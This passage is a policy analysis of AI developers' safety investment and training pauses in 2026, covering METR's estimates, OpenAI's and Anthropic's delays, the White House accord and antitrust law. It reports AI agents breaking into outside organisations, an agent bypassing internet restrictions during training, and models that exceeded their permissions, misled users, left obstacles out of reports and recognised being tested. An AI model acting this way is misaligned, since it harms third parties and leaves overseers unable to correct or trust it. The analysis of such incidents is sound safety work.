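Better controls may still fall behind if AI capabilities grow faster. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative unpublished, saying it could help rivals speed up.

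If this pace continues, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability. METR has roughly measured how fast capability is rising, at least for one developer, but nobody has published a comparable measure for Fudenberg and Koh's safety line. Counts of blocked actions or repaired faults can't substitute for one.

AI could speed up safety research as well. By the common reading of Anthropic's figures, safety makes up twice as large a share of AI-led research as of research in general, so researchers are not using the new tools only for capability work. But METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear test of success, such as making a program run faster. Some control research has such a test, like measuring how often a monitor catches a planted attack, but there is no clear test for whether a model would behave differently if it were sure nobody was watching. AI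 may therefore help most with the parts of safety that were already easiest to measure. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume alignment and safety would keep pace.

### Was the increase enough?

The optimists can point to the order of events. Anthropic began moving engineers to security in April, OpenAI paid for much wider monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic moved researchers away from capability work in November. Both companies also accepted delays. No law required these steps, and they are roughly what one would expect if developers respond to dangers they can see.

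Pessimists can cite the same sequence of events, because several of the largest increases came after models had escaped their limits. Anthropic had also found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The companies could stop these break-ins and repair the damage, but they may not be able to do so in a later failure.

Safety spending can rise steeply without catching up with other AI spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. If safety research took a constant 6%, it grew nearly fivefold, from about $72 million to $360 million, but so did the rest of the category. Anthropic has not published the earlier share, but it plans to report these figures regularly, and later ones should show whether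 the November transfers raised the share or only kept it from falling.

Some former employees of AI companies thought the effort to keep AI controllable was too small. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the beginning of September, warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic scientist who resigned shortly afterwards, said that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Former employees have seen more than outsiders, but the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave and speak out.

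Amodei replied in an essay of 12 September. As Infobae observes, it repeats much of Coxon's diagnosis and differs mainly over the remedy, since Amodei would not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. He did not argue that Anthropic spent enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for stronger safeguards in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

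Amodei gave a fuller defence of Anthropic's record to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised the company for, among other things, its massive spending on faster AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the decisions Amodei cited, including strict filters on biological information, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The decisions are also mostly precautions against people misusing AI. They show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety in general, but they are weaker evidence that it spends enough on keeping control of its own systems.

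The most telling reply may come from Anthropic, which wrote in its September post that it would "expect these numbers to shift" if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier development. It did not say which numbers or in which direction. But if it meant that safety would get a larger share of its computing power, Anthropic believes that competition is holding that share down.

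## What developers did when safety cost them time

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so it can afford more safety research. But it can't use that money to recover a month in which a rival pulls ahead. Decisions to delay a model are therefore better evidence for or against the pessimists' argument than budgets are, provided we know how much the developer gave up, why it did so, whether its rivals slowed down too, and whether outsiders could check.

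### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

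In the same update, OpenAI allowed itself to relax these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and would acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

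The best defence of this clause comes from Polborn's model, in which the danger depends only on the least careful developer, so the others can relax to match it without making anything worse. But if each developer's AI adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, a second careless release increases the total. The clause might also deter carelessness, since a rival gains less from cutting corners if OpenAI will do the same. The threat in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan works in roughly this way, but it does not deter a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary.

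Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that it dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

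This argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. In Gan's model, where all three developers are equally careful, restraint by one still lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 57%. If the developer that holds back is the most careful, the benefit is smaller and could disappear. Anthropic may well be right about its rivals, but each of them could use the same argument. A promise that lapses whenever others are careless also gives them little reason to be confident in Anthropic's restraint, and in an assurance game both sides need that confidence to keep from racing.

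Sam Altman took a different position in an August post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". By then OpenAI had paused some of its training, despite its clause about rivals. Anthropic, though founded on caution, was explaining why it did not need to pause, but three months later it announced a delay of its own.

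| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | Reason it gave | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public, February to June | About four months of general sales | The model's hacking ability | That the model was not on general sale |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face break-in | Nothing directly |
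| OpenAI pauses work on its best models, September | Up to 11 days | An agent got around internet restrictions | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Two to seven weeks without a new flagship | Poor results in alignment tests | That the release did not come |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment | A disclosure in its prospectus |
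| Anthropic keeps new models out of capability research, November | 14 days of each new model's help | Slowing AI's part in building its successors | Nothing directly |

### Keeping Mythos off the market

Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at breaking into software. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better it was at discovering flaws in practice. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

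According to Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who uses AI agents daily, the delay lasted from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back.

This is the longest delay in the table, but it is weak evidence about control. Anthropic was worried mainly about what customers might do with Mythos, and it could keep using the model itself during the delay. It may also have lost little revenue, because it was short of chips and could use those that would have run Mythos to serve customers of its other models. An unauthorised group also got around the restriction on the day of the announcement.

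Releasing a powerful model to selected partners first did become more common. By August OpenAI was doing it too, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI had its own worries about hacking by then, so it might have done so without Anthropic's example.

### A summer of break-ins

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of several incidents in which AI agents entered computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face had detected it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after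 an error in a test set-up gave the model internet access.

On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 loss-of-control incidents at that company alone.

Most of the incidents in KTVU's list happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers tell models to break into computer systems and sometimes remove the models' usual safeguards. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incidents look like deviations, because the damage was limited and people could stop it. But containment failed at four developers within a few months. These failures also gave each developer a self-interested reason to act, since a company whose agents attack strangers can expect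 lawsuits, lost customers and resignations.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It reported great cost and delay to its research but gave no figures.

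OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and a 2025 rule in its own framework required it to act in that case. The rule therefore seems to have had some effect even when following it delayed development. However, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the pause is weaker evidence that the company will follow the next version.

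Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping".

The pause also wasted fairly little computing capacity, since researchers moved most of the chips freed by the restrictions on Astra to other models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Optimists expect this kind of pressure from employees, though it weakens once employees believe the problem is under control.

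The second pause followed a failure in the environment that OpenAI had just spent weeks securing. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system again to test it.

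OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the outside. Finding these weaknesses made the pause useful, but it also showed that the August work had left serious gaps, which OpenAI discovered only because an agent used one.

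OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had come at "real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals met. OpenAI has an interest in stressing how much the pause hurt it, but its complaint about rivals is plausible. Developers learn about one another's released models within hours, but they can see little of the precautions their rivals take during training. A developer that pauses therefore can't tell whether it is catching up with its rivals on safety or giving them an advantage.

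### The cancelled flagship

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the task and permissions it was given, and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

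This may be the year's best example for optimists. A business that hands its accounts to an agent doesn't want one that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The same tests are directly relevant to controllability, because people can't correct a system that misleads them about what it has done.

OpenAI kept selling other models in the meantime. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.1 Sol，旗舰模型Astra因安全问题叫停* (2026) reports that it introduced the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference while training of its most capable models was on hold. The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of long professional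 tasks, at a fraction of the cost.

The extra weeks improved safety less than one might have hoped. In OpenAI's own tests, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed at honest reporting, among other things. Mowshowitz thinks even equal scores indicate lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

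### Training without the internet

When OpenAI resumed, it cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

Many people had urged developers to do this earlier. An OpenAI security engineer explained in September that it was difficult because thousands of researchers build and change training environments that draw on many outside tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

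OpenAI then built a large offline copy of the web for its models to search. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that by October, OpenAI considered live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. The precaution had looked like a permanent handicap, but most of the burden was one-time engineering work. OpenAI found this out only after several break-ins. Developers may also overestimate the burden of other safety measures they have never tried.

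### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. If so, it is the only pause of the year that was not prompted by a break-in or an alarming test result, though Anthropic had found three break-ins by its own models that summer.

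Tech Trenches puts the sceptical case well. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The company had also already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the business risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first call to slow the industry down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

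A reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so scandalous that an employee would expose it.

The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. But the prospectus tied the delay to preventing the theft of model weights, while the essay also gave alignment as a reason. Preventing theft is in Anthropic's commercial interest, so that part of the delay is weak evidence of its concern for control.

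On the lost time, Amodei replies that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, six weeks now brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

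Gan's model gives a lower estimate. Suppose Anthropic were level with two rivals and fell six weeks behind both. With the advantage that Gan assumes for a head start, its chance of winning would drop from 33% to 31%, or to 29% if that advantage were doubled. So the delay might erase half a lead and still have little effect on who wins, unless the contest is much more sensitive to timing than Gan supposes.

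The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the time to find better training methods, and the model may be stronger when it arrives. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn, and thought that Chinese developers were falling behind because it had become harder for them to train on the output of American models. If so, Anthropic held back at a time when it would lose unusually little ground to rivals. That would fit the incentives in the formal models, but it would be weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival close behind.

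### Fourteen days before a new model helps

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period that begins when it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer waiting period for every developer.

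The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A pause between generations gives people time to study each new model before it influences the next. Two weeks might be enough to notice an obvious fault passed from one model to its successor, such as a tendency to conceal mistakes, but probably not a subtle one.

The rule would set Anthropic back by much less than 14 days per model, because research continues with the older model. If a new model let researchers work 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the delay would be 2.3 days. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days.

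The rule also has the weakness Gan found in limits on capability research, since somebody has to decide which work counts as safety, and here Anthropic decides for itself. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay mentions no check on whether the company observes the 14 days and no log of the work a new model does during that period.

### What rivals shipped meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Gemini 4 Neon. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

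These releases can't establish that Anthropic slowed down while its rivals sped ahead. The models that came out in October and November must have begun training before Amodei announced his delay, so any response to the delay would show up in models released in 2027. The same lag applies to Anthropic's own releases, so its customers noticed no gap in November but may notice one next year.

Anthropic is holding back general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Outsiders can observe this hold, unlike the delay in pretraining. But it came three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the company had a new product to sell while it waited.

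### The market's reaction

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, WPXI reports. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. Optimists might also take it as a sign that investors reward caution.

That day was a bad one for such a test because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, which forced funds that track the indexes to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. According to Tech Trenches, the shares were up about 7% in the morning, so much of the rise came later in the day. Investors had also been able to read about the delay since October, before the shares were on sale, and the price should already have reflected it.

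We can infer only that any selling the essay prompted did not outweigh the other buying. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who thinks investors punish every safety measure. But shareholders may have been calm because they expected a short delay, in which case they would react differently to a year-long pause.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a short statement accusing the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", of weakening its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed by 18 November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Hiscott and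 Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days later.

The signatories have little else in common. They include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the writer known as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. People who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, but would not agree on what it should do instead. Some signatories also compete with Anthropic or would lose from the regulation it supports.

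The signatories are right that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, added that the company warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei defended the underlying strategy in his essay 12 days later. He accepted that leading the field also speeds it up. But he argued that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and promised that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

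That promise sets a much higher bar for stopping than the one Anthropic removed in February. The old policy called for a pause when safety measures were inadequate, which outsiders could at least try to judge. The new promise depends on whether Anthropic itself believes it can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can, or how the company would discover that it couldn't.

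### How far restraint by one company went

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 though no law or binding agreement required it, so competition does not make unilateral restraint impossible. But the delays were short, and nearly all of them also served the company's own interests. OpenAI had to repair an environment from which agents kept escaping, and it didn't want to sell a model that misled its users. Anthropic had valuable weights to protect. The part of Anthropic's six weeks spent on alignment is the most likely to have been a sacrifice beyond self-interest, but nobody outside the company knows how large that part was.

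Rivals copied some precautions more readily than others. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would too. Both companies tightened the limits on their newest models' internet access within weeks of each other. Neither is known to have stopped training because the other had. This is what one would expect if developers copy measures that are visible and easy to adopt but hesitate to match a delay they can't observe.

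Outside evaluators may make future delays easier to observe. OpenAI has signed agreements with four groups, and one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Such a group could confirm whether a run had stopped. Mowshowitz warns that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, because both want to protect their trade secrets.

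Half a dozen decisions at two companies are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Companies announce the pauses that make them look responsible, but they have less reason to mention proposed pauses that management refused, so we can't compare the two. Google, Meta and xAI may have delayed training without announcing it, or may never have considered a delay. We can conclude little from their silence, since Google also said nothing about its break-ins for four months.

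The length of the delays is easier to judge, because Amodei has said how much extra time he thinks would help. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could substantially reduce the risk, according to Business Standard. The six weeks he calls very substantial for one company in a close race is about 6 to 12 percent of that time.

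## Joint pledges, law and liability

Developers will gain the extra year or two that Amodei would like only if they slow down together or are made to. Pledges, laws and lawsuits can all help, but only if they address a reason developers invest too little in keeping AI controllable. Developers ignore most of the harm a disaster would do to others, and precautions lower their chance of winning the prize. They also know little about how careful their rivals are, so even a developer that would gladly match a rival's restraint can't tell whether the rival is showing any.

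### Four endorsements in nine hours

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally an international agreement that included China. Developers could coordinate through checkpoints, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. For example, a model that could break into software unaided would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer went further. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the work they let AI do on its successors.

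The other three executives endorsed less than this. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compares their statements and finds that no two proposed the same thing. Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct and pointed to his own plan for a standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without specifying what he agreed with. Two of the four companies therefore committed to letting in outside evaluators, but none made a specific commitment to slow down.

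The exchange could still have been useful if the developers are in an assurance game, where each needs only to believe that the others will hold back. But an executive who wants rivals to slow down loses nothing by praising the idea. Eight days earlier, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had asked developers for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. The endorsements were neither jointly negotiated nor verifiable. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all releasing new products by early October. Most of these were cheaper models and office tools, though, so they tell us little about whether anyone had slowed work at the frontier.

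### The White House accord

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would help China, and he preferred a promise of good conduct. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team (second) and an external auditor or evaluator (third) are each to check that these controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

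The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so six auditors could apply six different standards. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times.

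The accord does not change the prize or give anyone outside the companies a claim on them. It might help developers know more about one another, but only slightly, because the auditors report to the audited company's own board. A rival learns that an auditor exists, but it would need to know more before risking a delay of its own. Audits may still improve safety directly by finding faults that a company wants to fix anyway. In Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in safety work leaves a 54% chance of disaster if nothing limits speed.

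For nine weeks the commitments had no dates. On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
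| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a board committee to check compliance |

Under the last commitment, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

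None of the accord's deadlines had passed by 6 December. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with outside evaluators, but both had promised to do so before the accord existed. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had made no such promise, so their actions will be a better test of the accord. Even full compliance by January would show only that the companies had put the agreed arrangements in place. We would also need the auditors' findings, and some evidence of how the companies responded, to know whether the accord had increased investment in control.

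### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

Six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety or ask the government for regulation, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint by private agreement.

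The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement on the pace of AI development as a restriction of output, and a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

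One cited precedent concerns a society of professional engineers that forbade its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the rule and refused to consider the defence that competition itself was harmful. The ruling is especially awkward for the pessimists, who believe something close to that about AI.

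Holland & Knight expect courts to treat an agreement to invest jointly in safety research much more favourably than an agreement about speed, as long as each company sets its own timetable. A joint programme would let firms like the two in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example share the cost of research that neither would fund alone. In the first example, with three developers, joint research could reduce the direct cost of a safety measure, which is 2, but not the loss of 5 from falling behind. An agreement about speed could reduce that loss, but it would be legally risky.

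Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. They found little support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thought companies asking for both regulation and an exemption deserved deep suspicion. OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver, at least for talking about safety. Its chief lobbyist said it had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express).

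Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* helps explain how both sides could be right. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies may share technical information about cyberattacks with little legal risk. On the same principle, developers could presumably warn one another about a way that agents escape from test environments. The statement does not settle whether they may coordinate capabilities or release dates. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited developers to bring their concerns to him, and the department can review a proposed collaboration in advance. Most of the competition lawyers and economists who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also wanted official guidance instead of an exemption. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

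Firms may be able to pace AI development without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's plan, each firm watches its rival and responds, which American law generally allows competitors to do. But the plan requires them to see each other's unreleased models, and exchanging such details directly would risk a lawsuit. An independent evaluator or a government agency could collect the information and publish only what each side needs to know.

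The subscribers will have to prove that the executives agreed to something. The executives' public statements set no speed, date or limit, which makes them nearly useless for pacing AI development and gives the companies a good defence. A pact with precise limits and inspections would do more to pace development, but would be much easier to challenge in court.

### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

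Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, raises a different objection in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. He says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. David Bellamy, who works at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best. He argues that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model when it begins will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, adds that rivals that can't compete on quality may have to sell themselves or close.

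The reply depends on whom the limit applies to. A freeze on everybody would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind for as long as it lasted. But a limit on the frontier stops only those who have reached it, so the followers can catch up while the leaders wait. Fudenberg and Koh's plan even requires the leader to let them catch up. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare companies that are not at the frontier. California and New York both reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

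The objection is stronger against rules that the leaders write themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that companies with many lawyers would draft the rules and shut others out. A follower that caught up would also face the same limit as the leaders, with fewer chips and customers, and could not overtake them with a better model. Frosst, Bellamy and Le Pogam have commercial interests, as do the companies asking for a slowdown, and these interests don't settle who is right.

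Protecting incumbents might even improve safety, because a race among fewer firms is less dangerous in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Customers would then get more safety but also higher prices and slower improvement, and it would be better for a legislature to decide on that trade-off than for the companies that profit from it.

### What binding law requires

Some rules are already mandatory for developers. No US federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier models, so the main laws come from three US states and the European Union.

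| Law | When it applies | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
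| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers write these frameworks themselves. A developer that promises less can comply more easily and gives the state's attorney general less to sue over. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has written one framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy, which suggests that a company may submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developers had promised.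 The final law follows California's approach and omits this duty.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company did what it said it would do. Judging whether that was enough is harder and requires a standard other than the company's own commitments.

The European rules come closest to a duty to invest, because developers must reduce the serious risks they find as well as describe them. If the European Commission isn't satisfied, it can demand further measures or order a model off the European market. The law doesn't set how much a developer must spend or how small the remaining risk must be, so its effect depends largely on how firmly the Commission uses these powers.

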